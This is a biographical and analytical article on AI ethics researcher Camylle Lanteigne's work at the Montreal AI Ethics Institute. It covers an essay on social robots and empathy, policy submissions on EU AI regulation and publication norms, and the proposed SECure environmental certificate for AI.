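# Camylle Lanteigne: work at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and after

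## Who is Camylle Lanteigne, and how did they come to AI ethics?

Camylle Lanteigne is an AI ethics researcher who studied philosophy at McGill University in Montreal. They published with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit, in 2019 and 2020. They also worked at Algora Lab, a Université de Montréal research group on AI ethics and public deliberation.

The record of Lanteigne's career consists mostly of bylines, staff lists and papers, many of them co-written. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's (2020) June response to the European Commission's white paper on AI lists Lanteigne as an AI ethics researcher. The team list in the institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020) adds the role of workshop facilitator. The *Marc Antoine Dilhac* profile page at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) includes a 2021 article in French that Lanteigne wrote with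 six colleagues. A June 2020 contributor's note on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Public Policy* page, the closest source to a self-description, introduces Lanteigne as a master's student in public policy at Concordia University whose work on social robots and empathy had appeared on Vox, the American news site.

### The Montreal AI Ethics Institute

Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) in 2018 to spread public understanding of AI ethics, which its *About* page calls "democratizing AI ethics literacy". Gupta had earned a computer science degree at McGill in 2015 and became a machine learning engineer at Microsoft. In 2017, while he was building a startup to predict the outcomes of mental health treatment, the United Nations invited him to its AI for Good Global Summit. Gupta told Akif (2019), in *Exploring the ethical implications of AI*,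 that the discussions there persuaded him that AI ethics was a bigger problem than one startup could address. Another reason, he told Abitbol (2020) in *The Ethics of AI in Medtech*, was that Europe was well ahead on these questions and hardly anyone in Canada was discussing them.

In 2017 Gupta started a discussion group that held free public meetups in Montreal. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2024), participants did assigned readings beforehand, debated in small groups and then compared notes as a whole group. By Akif's count, more than 1,400 people had taken part by March 2019. Specialists finishing doctorates in AI debated self-driving cars with schoolteachers and undergraduates. Butalid, then associate director of McGill's Dobson Centre for Entrepreneurship, recalls in the institute's *Open Letter* (2024) that he advised Gupta to build an organisation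 around the community and trust that the money would follow. He registered the institute's web domain in May 2018.

Gupta complained to Akif that AI ethics was "mostly talk and very little action", and he used the meetups to contribute to public consultations. When the Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of AI, a set of ethical guidelines, opened for comments in November 2017, Gupta organised seven meetings to discuss its seven proposed principles. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, scientific co-director of the declaration, praised him for it. Dilhac founded Algora Lab in 2019, so the founders of Lanteigne's two later workplaces already knew each other's work.

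Gupta died on 30 September 2024, aged 31. Butalid considered closing the institute, decided against it, and took over its leadership.

### From philosophy at McGill

Lanteigne does not appear to have published a first-person account of moving into AI ethics. The best evidence is *Social Robots and Empathy* (Lanteigne, 2019), an essay that the institute posted on 27 July 2019. Lanteigne signed it "Honours Philosophy, McGill University", without mentioning a position at the institute.

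Lanteigne may have come to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute through McGill. Both of the institute's founders had ties to the university, and a late 2019 listing on the institute's site includes essays by two more of McGill's philosophy students, Dalia Renzullo and Audrey Balogh. A byline there therefore doesn't prove that someone had a job at the institute. Gupta told Abitbol that the institute had run a cohort of interns in the summer of 2019, which fits the date of Lanteigne's essay, and Akif reported plans for ten research fellows to start that summer. Neither account names Lanteigne, so this remains a guess.

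The essay is more informative about Lanteigne's interests than about their employment. It asks a question from moral psychology, which is what happens to people's capacity to care about each other once they can buy a companion that suits them perfectly. It doesn't discuss biased data or opaque algorithms, the usual subjects of AI ethics in 2019.

### The case against the perfect companion

Lanteigne begins with the news. Readers can now choose outlets that match what they already believe, and a person who feels entitled to "alternative facts", a phrase from Donald Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway, has no reason to find out why anyone disagrees. Lanteigne argues that social robots will have the same effect on companionship, because they let people have exactly what they want without compromise. A social robot here is a physical, autonomous machine built to communicate and interact with people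 socially, a definition from Kate Darling, an MIT researcher who studies how people treat robots.

Lanteigne borrows from the philosopher Charles Harvey the idea that hurried, constantly interrupted reading and messaging have made people emotionally shallow, while empathy needs long, unhurried contact. The argument depends heavily on this idea, since Lanteigne later explains the appeal of robots by saying that people are already losing the ability to empathise with each other. Lanteigne supports it with Harvey's philosophical paper on sex robots and cites no measurement of empathy over time.

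**Can people empathise with a robot?** Lanteigne takes empathy to be a response to another's emotional state, together with some understanding of what is going on in their mind. Robots have no such states, but Lanteigne thinks that emotional behaviour is enough to make people imagine them. Lanteigne's evidence includes a 2010 brain-imaging study by Chaminade and colleagues. They looked for "resonance", in which the brain systems a person uses for their own emotions also become active when they see someone else's. Lanteigne reads the study as showing that areas associated with joy, anger and disgust responded when people watched a robot's face express those emotions.

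The other evidence concerns Pleo, a robotic baby dinosaur sold as a toy. Owners blogged that their Pleos were "born" when first switched on and got tired or scared. One owner whose Pleo had peeling skin wrote that it was as if the robot were sick. Darling gave Pleos to small groups and asked them to tie up, strike and "kill" the toys, which whimper when hurt. Some participants shielded the robots with their own bodies or got in the way of teammates.

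Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues ran a more controlled test, described in Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*. They showed forty volunteers videos of someone either tormenting a robot, which cried and choked, or petting it, which made it purr. For comparison, they also used clips of a person dressed in green and of a plain green box. The volunteers had a definite emotional response to what happened to the robot.

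This is the best-supported part of the essay. The brain imaging adds less than it seems to, because Lanteigne claims only that empathy requires, at a minimum, being able to perceive another's emotions, and one can read a face without caring. The experimental participants minded even though they had no history with the robots, whereas people who blog about a toy dinosaur are likely to be unusually fond of it.

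Masahiro Mori, a Japanese roboticist, proposed that people warm to machines as the machines become more humanlike, until the likeness gets close and people suddenly feel revulsion. This drop in warmth is called the "uncanny valley". Researchers disagree about its cause. Lanteigne adopts a hypothesis by Angelucci, Graziani and Grazia Rossi, who attribute the revulsion to disgust. They distinguish physical disgust, a bodily reaction to contaminants, from moral disgust, a kind of intellectual repugnance, and hold that evolution has intertwined the two. In their view, a humanoid that causes physical disgust will therefore provoke moral repugnance too, and empathy becomes very difficult. They suggest that dehumanisation, the denial of humanness or of particular human traits to other people, may connect disgust with the uncanny valley.

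Lanteigne reverses the hypothesis and applies it to human beings. People do not readily empathise with whatever disgusts them. Lanteigne, for example, would feel little empathy for a gruesome murderer struggling with prison life, and more for a minor drug dealer in the same position. If robots somehow led people to find each other morally disgusting, they would lose empathy for each other and then dehumanise each other.

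In the hypothesis, moral disgust arises from physical disgust, but Lanteigne concedes that robots are unlikely to make people physically disgusted by one another any time soon. The argument therefore needs another source of moral disgust. Without one, it supports only the more modest claim that disgust and empathy work against each other.

Lanteigne argues that a robot would be easier to empathise with than a person because its owner can have it programmed to meet every physical, intellectual and emotional wish. A human partner is sometimes curt after a bad day or too busy to fetch the children from school, and staying with that person takes an effort of empathy. A robot that is always cheerful and obliging requires no such effort. Lanteigne admits that it may seem extreme to think anyone would prefer a machine because it never forgets to take out the trash, and relies on Harvey's account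 of emotional decline to make the preference believable.

The robots in the studies are nothing like the ones in Lanteigne's argument. People felt for Pleo because it whimpered, peeled and seemed to be in pain, which are all signs of need. A companion that is never sad, tired or hurt would be easy to like or live with, but it gives its owner very little to empathise with, at least if empathy means responding to another's emotional state. Lanteigne could still argue, without mentioning empathy, that comfort with machines makes people less patient with each other, but the studies of robot empathy would no longer support the claim.

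Lanteigne reasons that people generally think their own morals superior, and so may find the morals of those they disagree with repugnant. Empathy helps them get past this disgust. Lanteigne cites work by the psychologists Butrus and Witenberg on empathy as one predictor of tolerance towards people who are different. If a robot shares its owner's ethnicity, religion and moral preferences, the owner has company without having to tolerate anyone. With empathy already weak, the owner then has less ability and less incentive to overcome disgust.

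This is plausible, but it explains only why existing disgust would persist, not why someone who felt no disgust towards a neighbour would begin to feel it after buying a robot. And even if a trait predicts tolerance across a group of people, losing it may not make any of them intolerant.

Lanteigne calls the result dehumanisation on the grounds that people will come to seem "too human", meaning too complex and unpredictable compared with a companion made to order. Lanteigne again draws on Harvey, who claims that weak empathy makes it harder to "tolerate the complexity of others". This is the most striking idea in the essay, but it involves an unstated change of definition. Angelucci and colleagues define dehumanising people as denying them human traits, whereas Lanteigne's robot owner sees those traits clearly and is tired of them. By the conclusion, Lanteigne uses the term to mean no longer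 treating people with respect and empathy. That would be bad, but it is closer to impatience or contempt than to the denial of human traits described in the hypothesis Lanteigne borrows.

### Religious robots and beaten robots

Besides love robots, Lanteigne gives two cases in which the harm could soon appear. The first is robots that care for children and the elderly. Families and institutions will want such a robot to fit their "moral universe", a phrase from the scholar James McBride, and this will shape what it teaches, how it responds and even how it looks. Someone who spends their days with a robot designed to match their faith never has their beliefs challenged or learns what is valuable in other people's. Lanteigne considers this especially serious because religion has been central to so many conflicts.

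This argument is stronger because it rests on missed encounters and doesn't need disgust. Its weak point is the comparison with life without a robot, since a religious family might otherwise have hired a carer of its own faith or sent the children to a religious school. Near the end of the essay, Lanteigne grants that people have always preferred the company of those like themselves, but replies that being able to program a friend, carer or lover is new. It is new, but the essay has no evidence on how much further a robot would narrow a life that is already narrow.

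The other case is the physical abuse of robots. Following Darling, Lanteigne worries that a person who beats a machine that displays pain may grow numb to displays of pain, and so find it easier to hurt creatures that really suffer. Here the danger comes from *failing* to empathise with the robot, so Lanteigne accepts that both empathising and not empathising with social robots could damage empathy towards people.

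That concession is a bigger problem for the main thesis than Lanteigne acknowledges. The worry about abuse depends on the idea that habits formed on machines carry over to people. If so, gentleness towards a robot should carry over as well, and owners who fuss over a peeling Pleo ought to become kinder. The main thesis depends instead on the idea that robots are a substitute, so that affection for them leaves less for other people. Lanteigne never explains why cruelty would carry over to people but kindness would not.

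A defender can answer that both habits carry over and both are bad, because being kind to something that never disagrees exercises only the easy part of empathy, and hitting something that cries is practice in ignoring pain. But this answer applies only to a flawless companion. A robot that could be ill, stubborn or upset might be good training in empathy.

Darling had left open how robots affect people's empathy. In *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (Lalji, 2015), she said that she could tell from people's behaviour towards a robot in her experiments whether they were high or low in empathy, but this does not show whether the robot changes them. She hoped that robots might improve people's empathy, as animals do in therapy with children, and she also wanted to know whether lifelike machines could desensitise people. Lanteigne takes up only the second possibility.

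Darling had discussed legal protection for robots, modelled on animal abuse laws, partly on the Kantian ground that treating animals or robots inhumanely makes a person inhumane. Three months after Lanteigne's essay, Renzullo described this position and rejected it in another essay for the institute.

Psychologists have since taken up the subject too. Penn State's *Consortium Members Publish Interdisciplinary Robotics Paper* (2026) announced an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* on the empathy people express towards embodied social robots and the empathy they receive from them. Lanteigne says little about receiving empathy from robots, though this may be most of their appeal to a lonely person.

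To test the thesis, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to live with an agreeable robot, a robot that sometimes objects, or no robot, and then measure how they treat other people, ideally people who annoy them. The robot that objects matters most because Lanteigne's complaint is about people getting their own way, and comparing robot owners with everyone else would not isolate that effect. The experiment could also use chatbots, because Lanteigne's reasoning about companionship tailored to the user applies equally to them, although Lanteigne's definition of a social robot excludes them.

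Lanteigne does not propose such a test, or any rule for designers or legislators. They end the essay by calling for serious thought about how to bring social robots into society without excluding people.

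## What did Lanteigne do at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute?

Dated documents show that Lanteigne was on the institute's staff from June to October 2020. In those months, Lanteigne summarised research papers for a general audience, wrote an essay on cognitive bias and was a named contact for two reports that drew on public workshops. One report responded to a European Commission consultation on AI, and the other proposed rules for publishing risky AI research.

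Lanteigne's title varied between documents. The team list in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, the first edition of the institute's quarterly digest, has "Researcher, Workshop Facilitator". The institute's *European Commission's Whitepaper on AI 2020* (2020), also from June, has only "AI Ethics Researcher". In September, the institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) added "Research Manager" and listed Lanteigne as an ethics analyst at Algora Lab as well. The institute's October team list went back to the June wording. Lanteigne may have been promoted without the October list being updated, but one document is weak evidence for that.

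Lanteigne had probably left by January 2021. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* does not include them in its team list or its acknowledgments of outside contributors, and neither does *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (April 2021). An undated institute staff page lists Lanteigne among its alumni and mentions a "background in applied environmental awareness". That page must be later than the April report, because its alumni include Victoria Heath and Mo Akif, who were still on the team that month.

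Lanteigne's starting date is less certain. They may have joined before June 2020, but their 2019 essay on social robots doesn't prove it. Two other McGill students, Balogh and Renzullo, also wrote for the site that year, and only Balogh was on the team by October 2020.

### Research summaries

Lanteigne signed at least four summaries of other people's work for the institute's website in the summer of 2020. The first, posted on 8 June, covered a paper on how to report the energy use and carbon emissions of machine learning. Another, posted on 17 June, covered a review by fifty experts of AI governance in 2019. In July Lanteigne summarised *Classical Ethics in A/IS*, a text from the engineering association IEEE, and in August a work on AI in education.

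Each chapter of the 2020 State of AI Ethics reports had long summaries of research under "Go Deep" and short summaries of news articles under "Go Wide". The June and October editions both include the carbon paper, and the October edition also includes the governance review and the IEEE text. The titles match those of Lanteigne's summaries, but the contents pages did not credit individual summarisers until January 2021, so they don't confirm who wrote the versions in the reports.

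Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, wrote the foreword to the October edition. She praised the reports for being free and for concentrating on what organisations actually do, at a time when there were more than 180 sets of AI ethics principles, many of them repetitive. She also thought that the reports, like most work in AI ethics, were too focused on the West.

### From workshop to submission

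The institute's staff usually answered public consultations by reading the policy documents, holding public discussions, and writing a response that combined their own analysis with what they had heard. They did something similar in early 2020, when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada invited the institute to comment on AI and privacy, and included feedback from the institute's community in their response. Lanteigne also co-wrote a June 2020 response to a contact tracing app proposed by Mila, the Quebec AI institute. That response appeared under the staff's names and followed this process less visibly.

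The institute held workshops for the publication norms report on 13 and 20 May 2020 with Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups. The workshops on the European white paper followed on 27 May and 3 June. Staff finished their response to the white paper quickly, and its footnotes show that they were still checking references on 14 June.

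The views of members of the public who attended the workshops are easy to find in only one of the fifteen answers in the response to the Commission, the one on biometric identification. They had talked about contact tracing during the pandemic, and doubted that governments and large technology companies would delete the data afterwards. They also rejected the idea that privacy had to compete with the public good, since it mattered more whether the apps worked at all. One participant proposed asking for a good reason *not* to regulate facial recognition, and the staff adopted this argument.

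The publication norms report credits the workshops on its first page but does not mark which ideas came from them. Neither report gives attendance figures or describes the participants. The workshops may have shaped the staff's thinking throughout, but readers can't tell which ideas were widely shared and which came from a single participant whose remark the staff liked.

### The response to the European Commission

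The Commission's white paper, published in February 2020, set out options for promoting and regulating AI in Europe. People could respond through an accompanying questionnaire by ticking boxes, scoring proposals from 1 to 5 and adding comments of up to 500 characters. The institute's staff completed it and attached a longer document that began with fifteen recommendations and explained their reasons.

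They gave top marks to supporting research and only 2 out of 5 to promoting AI in the public sector, arguing that adopting a technology is not valuable in itself. They also disliked the white paper's reference to a "race for global leadership", which they thought could restrict the movement of people and knowledge and reward developers for pursuing metrics instead of quality.

The staff argued that a ban on facial recognition would reduce discrimination and violations of fundamental rights. IBM had announced days earlier that it would stop developing the technology because of concerns about racial profiling, and the staff took this as a sign that a ban was not premature.

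Their answers elsewhere were softer. The Commission's questionnaire asked about biometric identification in public places, such as face recognition, and offered a permanent ban as one option. The staff instead chose a moratorium, under which nobody should use such systems in public until the EU had specific rules for them. They also recommended that any biometric system put into use serve its purpose and be the best way of doing the job.

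**A right to challenge decisions.** The staff worried less about inaccuracy than about how people react to it. They used "mathwashing" to mean unwarranted trust in a system because it is mathematical, and "token human" to mean an overseer who doesn't understand the system well enough to catch its mistakes. They proposed a "right to negotiate", taken from the institute's earlier submission to Canada's privacy commissioner. European data protection law already lets people object to some uses of their data. The right to negotiate would also let them learn the reasons for a business decision, whether or not a machine made it, and argue that some factors were wrong or offer new information.

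This would help someone a bank turned down because of an error in its records. It would do less for someone who disagreed with the bank's policy, because the proposal doesn't specify who judges the challenge. If the bank does, the customer can make a case, but no independent body would decide it.

The Commission had suggested limiting new compulsory requirements to high-risk uses of AI, but the staff wanted similar requirements for medium-risk and low-risk systems. They gave the example of seemingly harmless software that labels the photographs on a phone. Google's version once labelled a picture of two Black people as "gorillas". They added that companies could use the photographs to train riskier technology without the owners' consent, and that loosely regulated simple components could end up inside complex systems.

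The example is a good one, but it shows only that the people who sort systems by risk can get it wrong. The obvious remedy is to sort them better or to move a system up a level when it causes harm. The staff would instead apply record-keeping, human oversight and the other requirements to every photo organiser and spam filter. They don't estimate what this would cost, although elsewhere in the document they worry about small companies that can't afford AI expertise. They also ask for a "graduated approach" to explainability, with stricter demands in some settings than in others. The two positions are compatible if every system has the same duties and only how strictly they apply varies, but they don't spell this out.

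The staff also recommended a voluntary labelling scheme, supported by economic incentives, for systems that are not high-risk. Their model was SECure, the social and environmental certificate that Gupta and Lanteigne had just proposed with Sara Kingsley.

In the list of recommendations, this seems to conflict with the demand for compulsory standards, since a voluntary label would add little if the law already held low-risk systems to similar standards. The staff resolve most of the conflict in their detailed answers, where they explain that they would prefer compulsory measures and offer labels in case the Commission decides against them. The summary at the front omits that order of preference, and a busy official might have read nothing else. A label could also work alongside compulsory rules if it covered something they left out. The mandatory requirements in the questionnaire covered matters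 such as data quality, accuracy and liability, but not environmental impact, which SECure does cover.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, kept the approach the staff had opposed. Most of its binding requirements apply to high-risk systems. Lighter transparency duties apply to some others, such as chatbots, and developers of the remaining systems can follow voluntary codes of conduct. The institute's fallback was therefore closer to the eventual law than its first choice.

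The Act restricts facial recognition without banning it outright. It prohibits building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, and it bars the police from identifying people remotely in public in real time, with exceptions for purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack. People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, which is roughly the first half of the right to negotiate. The closest match is on human oversight. The staff had wanted overseers who understand the system, and the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of this shows that the institute influenced the law, since many other groups made similar points in the consultation.

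### How to publish risky research

Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath's report on publication norms starts from the observation that journals usually judge a paper on its scientific merit and ignore what people might do with it. In June 2020, for example, researchers had pressed the publisher Springer to withdraw a paper whose authors claimed to predict criminality from faces. The report has six initial recommendations:

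1. Give editors tools for difficult decisions, such as benchmarks or outside expert panels, and keep a record of papers rejected as too risky.
2. Allow extra pages for negative results, which researchers seldom publish.
3. Build a network of peers to assess the risks and benefits of new models. Reviewers could borrow the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and judge a model as if they didn't know their own place in society, perhaps with the help of fictional personas.
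4. Require a statement of broader impact with every paper.
5. Require researchers to publish their expected results, including social effects, before they begin.
6. Make risk part of peer review, and set stricter conditions for more dangerous work.

For the sixth, the authors sketch a scoring system. Editors list risks and weight each by how bad its consequences would be. Each reviewer picks the risks that apply to a paper and scores their likelihood from 0 to 5. The reviewer then multiplies each risk's weight by its likelihood and adds up the results. The paper's score is the average of the reviewers' totals. If it is above a set threshold, editors could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter conditions.

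Averaging the reviewers' scores can rank a grave danger below several minor ones. Suppose that one of three reviewers notices a grave danger in a paper, with a weight of 10 and a likelihood of 5, while the other two see nothing wrong. The paper scores about 17. If all three reviewers find four minor risks in another paper, each with a weight of 2 and a likelihood of 3, that paper scores 24. The system would flag it before the first paper, even though the first may contain a danger that only a specialist could recognise. Taking the highest score instead of the average would help, but it would also produce more false alarms. The formula also leaves out benefits, which the authors want reviewers to consider elsewhere in the report.

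The fourth recommendation followed the example of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which had begun to require impact statements in 2020. Its organisers also appointed an ethics advisor and introduced ethics reviews that year, according to CIFAR's *A focus on ethics in AI research* (2021). Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath wanted other conferences to do the same, but warned that the requirement would become counterproductive if the statements turned into "yet another 'ethics stamp'" on poorly conceived research. They argued that researchers should think about impact before they start a project and let it guide their methods, instead of writing something afterwards to avoid rejection.

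The warning is hard to reconcile with the recommendation. A conference that requires a statement at submission gets it when the work is finished, and gives researchers exactly the motive that the report condemns. The fifth recommendation addresses the timing, because researchers would have to write down the expected effects in advance, but it doesn't address the motive. The report even suggests a list of journalists who would be interested in a project's benefits, which would encourage researchers to exaggerate those benefits.

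NeurIPS dropped the compulsory separate statement in 2021. Authors now fill in a checklist on subjects such as reproducibility and ethics, and one question is whether the paper discusses possible harms to society. They can answer "no" if they justify it. Ethics reviewers can still look at papers that raise concerns. A checklist makes the question harder to overlook, but it is quicker to complete than a written statement, and most authors still fill it in after doing the research.

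### What stricter norms could cost

The authors list seven possible drawbacks of stricter norms, some of them serious. Newcomers in countries with little AI research might not know the rules and could lose out. Companies that have invested in a model might use "responsible release" as an excuse to suppress bad news about it. Editors might overstate the dangers of work by marginalised researchers in order to reject it. To guard against this, the authors propose an appeal to a second committee and a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each decision.

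That list conflicts with another part of the report, where the authors endorse "strategic silence", which means not drawing attention to harmful material. A public list of papers that experts considered too dangerous to print, with explanations, would draw attention to them. A confidential record open to auditors would avoid this but would be less useful to a researcher who suspects discrimination.

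They also consider whether rejected work might move to a "black market" for research. They think this unlikely because researchers at universities and companies need reputable publications to advance their careers. Yet a few paragraphs later they complain that dubious work on preprint servers, where anyone can read papers before peer review, has strongly affected public opinion about AI. If so, rejected authors would lose prestige but could still reach readers without a black market.

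### An essay on time and bias

Neither report separates Lanteigne's ideas from those of their colleagues. Lanteigne's essay of 13 September 2020, *The Unnoticed Cognitive Bias Secretly Shaping the AI Agenda*, is more personal. Lanteigne wrote it after colleagues asked for more about temporal bias, the ways people's thinking about time distorts their judgement.

Lanteigne defines cognitive biases as beliefs and impressions that people hold without reasoning or evidence, or have never questioned. One example is the assumption that time is linear, which some Indigenous peoples in Australia and North America don't share, as they understand time as circular. Another is the preference for quick rewards. If 85 per cent of the photographs in a dataset show white men, a researcher may add other faces and consider the problem solved, because dealing with the racism and sexism behind the dataset would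 take far longer. Choosing the quick fix isn't always a bias, since it may address the only part of the problem the researcher can affect. Lanteigne criticizes people who choose it just because the reward comes sooner.

Lanteigne takes three more biases from the psychologists Sanna and Schwarz. People are more confident about distant events than near ones, they underestimate how long a task will take, and once they know how something turned out, they think it was obvious all along. An AI team might therefore promise an accurate and fair model, run out of time and cut short its tests for unfair treatment. This is a problem for the publication norms report of the same month. If people are most confident when a project is far off, researchers who are asked to predict its social effects before they begin will be at their most optimistic.

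In the essay, Lanteigne credits effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, with the idea that people unthinkingly favour those alive today. Someone who believes that all human lives have equal value, and who could do more good for people born 200 years from now, has a reason to help them instead. Lanteigne notes possible objections, such as that we may not be able to reliably help future people, or that humanity may no longer exist by then.

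Lanteigne disagreed with the many effective altruists who conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause disasters as serious as human extinction, and that people should work on the danger now. Lanteigne was "very skeptical of AGI being a risk", particularly one that deserved serious resources at the time. They added that they had no serious arguments to turn this scepticism into a firm position, and linked to articles on both sides. By the essay's definition, a belief without worked-out reasoning may be a bias, but Lanteigne had questioned theirs and did not ask anyone else to share it.

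## What is the SECure certificate, and would it work?

Lanteigne had doubts about AGI, but not about the damage that ordinary AI was already doing. Three months before the essay on bias, *SECure* (Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley, 2020) proposed a certificate that would show buyers how much carbon an AI product was responsible for and how its makers treated people's data. The certificate appears never to have got past the proposal stage. Several of its rules would make an AI label more honest, but *SECure* leaves open how to measure carbon and how to combine it with privacy in a single mark.

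### Costs that buyers don't see

Training a large model takes a lot of electricity, data and specialised hardware. Gupta and colleagues complain that hardly anyone who benefits from a model sees this resource use. Developers concentrate on accuracy, and customers encounter AI as one more feature in software they already use. Gupta and colleagues also mention the people who label training data, a "shadow workforce" whose pay and conditions they consider unjust. They wanted a label that would guide buyers as fair-trade marks do.

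The price of the hardware also keeps people out of research. An undergraduate with a laptop can't train a large model, and neither can most researchers outside rich universities and companies. The SECure paper therefore treats carbon emissions and inequality as partly the same problem, since a method that needs less computing power emits less and lets more people take part.

They worry, though, that researchers will see energy-efficient AI as "second class" if it is slightly less accurate. They think only an overhaul of the field's culture would prevent this.

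### The four parts

Compute-efficient machine learning means getting nearly the same results from less computation. Quantisation, for instance, stores a model's numbers with less precision so that cheaper chips can handle them. The SECure paper also mentions purpose-built chips, and models small enough for devices with a few kilobytes of memory.

Federated learning trains one shared model on many people's devices. Each device learns from its owner's data and sends back only changes to the model, so a company never has to collect everyone's data in one place. "SECure: A Social and Environmental Certificate for AI Systems" presents this mainly as a way to protect privacy. The paper suggests that federated learning could also lower emissions where the devices run on clean electricity, but acknowledges that a large data centre with clean power might do better, and that someone still has to check.

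Data sovereignty means that people control how others use their data, for what purposes and for how long, and can withdraw their consent. Withdrawing consent is difficult once a company has trained a model on the data, because engineers usually have to retrain the model to remove the data's influence. Retraining uses energy, so respecting data sovereignty could raise a system's emissions. The authors do not discuss this conflict. They also want SECure to accommodate Indigenous communities that ask for their data to stay on their land, but they leave the details to later research.

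The remaining part is the certificate itself, which would resemble LEED, a widely used rating for green buildings.

### Rules for an honest certificate

Gupta and colleagues point out a weakness in existing certificates. A company can print the certifier's mark on everything it sells, but customers rarely see the Statement of Applicability, which lists the parts of a system that the certificate covers. An inspector might have examined only data storage, for example, while customers assume that the AI model passed too. SECure would make the statement part of the certificate.

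Certificates would also go out of date quickly, because some AI systems keep learning after release and may soon differ from the version that was inspected. Small companies might not be able to afford frequent inspections. The SECure paper therefore proposes automating as much of the process as possible and giving away software that helps companies comply. Several certifiers would compete on price while using the same measurements. The certificate's wording would have to make sense to ordinary buyers.

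*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reviews management research on why certificates fail. Some fail because holders don't meet the requirements, and others because meeting the requirements doesn't solve the problem. To keep holders compliant, the paper recommends repeated assessments by independent experts who gather their own evidence. It also warns that a burdensome process can put off companies that deserve the certificate.

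SECure's short-lived, cheap certificates fit this advice, but the automation fits less well. For that, the authors suggest Deon, a tool that adds an ethics checklist to a data science project. Software can confirm that a team ticked the box about consent, but it can't confirm that people actually consented. Competition among certifiers is risky too, because a company that wants an easy inspection can hire whoever offers one. Shared measurements would limit this, but the authors don't say who would supervise the certifiers.

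### Counting the carbon

The basic carbon calculation is simple:

emissions = electricity used (kWh) × the grid's emissions per kWh

Researchers usually give the result in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts other greenhouse gases on the same scale as carbon dioxide.

Suppose, to use invented round numbers, that training a model takes 100,000 kWh. On a clean grid that emits 50 grams of CO2e per kWh, the training emits 5 tonnes. On a coal-heavy grid that emits 800 grams, it emits 80 tonnes. Engineers on the coal-heavy grid who halved their electricity use would still emit 40 tonnes, eight times as much as competitors on the clean grid who hadn't cut theirs. A company's carbon label can therefore depend more on its location than on the design of its models. That is reasonable if the aim is to cut emissions, but it does little for the outsiders the certificate was meant to help, since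 a student with a laptop can't choose how the local grid generates its electricity.

In 2020 researchers disagreed about whether electricity was the right thing to measure. Gupta and colleagues report that the teams of Strubell, Lacoste and Henderson worked with carbon per kWh, whereas Schwartz's team preferred to count floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The count doesn't depend on which machine runs the model, so it is useful for comparing two designs. Henderson's team objected that the count is an unreliable guide to energy use. Chips differ in efficiency, and moving data also takes power.

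Gupta and colleagues promised a method that would consider each position, but did not choose between them. Energy use seems a fairly clear choice for a certificate, because a buyer who wants to reduce emissions needs to know it. An operation count suits a researcher comparing algorithms, but a buyer should accept an estimate based on one only when nobody has measured the energy use.

A certifier would also have to decide whether to count carbon offsets, which are payments for cutting emissions elsewhere. The authors distrust the environmental claims of large technology companies, which have an incentive to look green, but they accept that offsets might be the most effective option. If offsets count, the company on the coal-heavy grid could buy enough of them to report zero emissions instead of 80 tonnes.

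Lanteigne and her co-authors also planned software to show developers the environmental impact of each task as they worked. Their example is converting about 250 MB of data from JSON, a programmers' format, into a spreadsheet-friendly file of more than 500 MB. They argue that the impact of such tasks adds up across many organisations, but they don't estimate the total.

### One mark for carbon, privacy and labour

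The formula for measuring computing efficiency was still experimental, and the SECure paper gives none for combining efficiency with anything else. If a certifier added up points, a company could make up for careless handling of personal data by running a very efficient model, and a customer who cared about privacy couldn't tell from the total.

The lack of labour standards is a bigger gap. The paper discusses the treatment of data labellers at the start, but none of SECure's four parts covers wages or working conditions. A company that underpays its labellers could satisfy all four and display the mark, which its creators compare to fair trade.

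LEED suggests a partial answer, because a building must meet compulsory requirements before points for other features can earn it a rating. SECure could likewise set minimum standards for privacy and labour and grade only the carbon. Qu, Hou and colleagues (2026) propose a similar structure for a different purpose in *Right Model, Right Task*. A model would first have to meet a given standard on a type of task. The label would then grade it from A to G on its expected emissions per *successful* task, counting the emissions from failed attempts.

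This would partly answer the worry about second-class AI, since efficient models would compete only on work they can do. It would also identify models that look efficient but keep failing. Qu and colleagues cite a coding test in which a model's unsuccessful runs used, on average, more than twice as much energy as its successful ones. They estimate that matching models to tasks would have cut generative AI's emissions in 2025 from 47 million tonnes to 17 million, although this relies on rough assumptions about how capable a model needs to be for the tasks people give it.

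Another option is to issue separate marks, as Cihon and colleagues recommended for a certificate that IEEE was developing to cover transparency, accountability and bias. Buyers would learn more from separate marks than from a total, but a company whose product got an A for carbon and an F for privacy could still advertise only the A.

Dropping privacy and labour would make the certificate easier to run, but Cihon and colleagues warn that narrow criteria can shift problems to areas they don't cover. For example, an AI system might need more computing power to meet a performance standard, which would increase its environmental harm.

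### Would buyers act on it?

Gupta and colleagues expected informed customers to choose greener products and companies to follow them. They thought social pressure would help, as they believed it had with electric cars, because people like to be seen doing the right thing. But other people can't usually see which model someone used to draft an email, as they can see an electric car in the drive.

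The authors planned surveys to find out what users and practitioners wanted from a certificate. A later experiment by other researchers gives some idea of how users might react. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people in Britain to choose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. When participants saw only the stars, 4.7 per cent chose the weaker chatbot. When they also saw energy grades, an F for the stronger chatbot and a B for the weaker, 39.3 per cent chose it.

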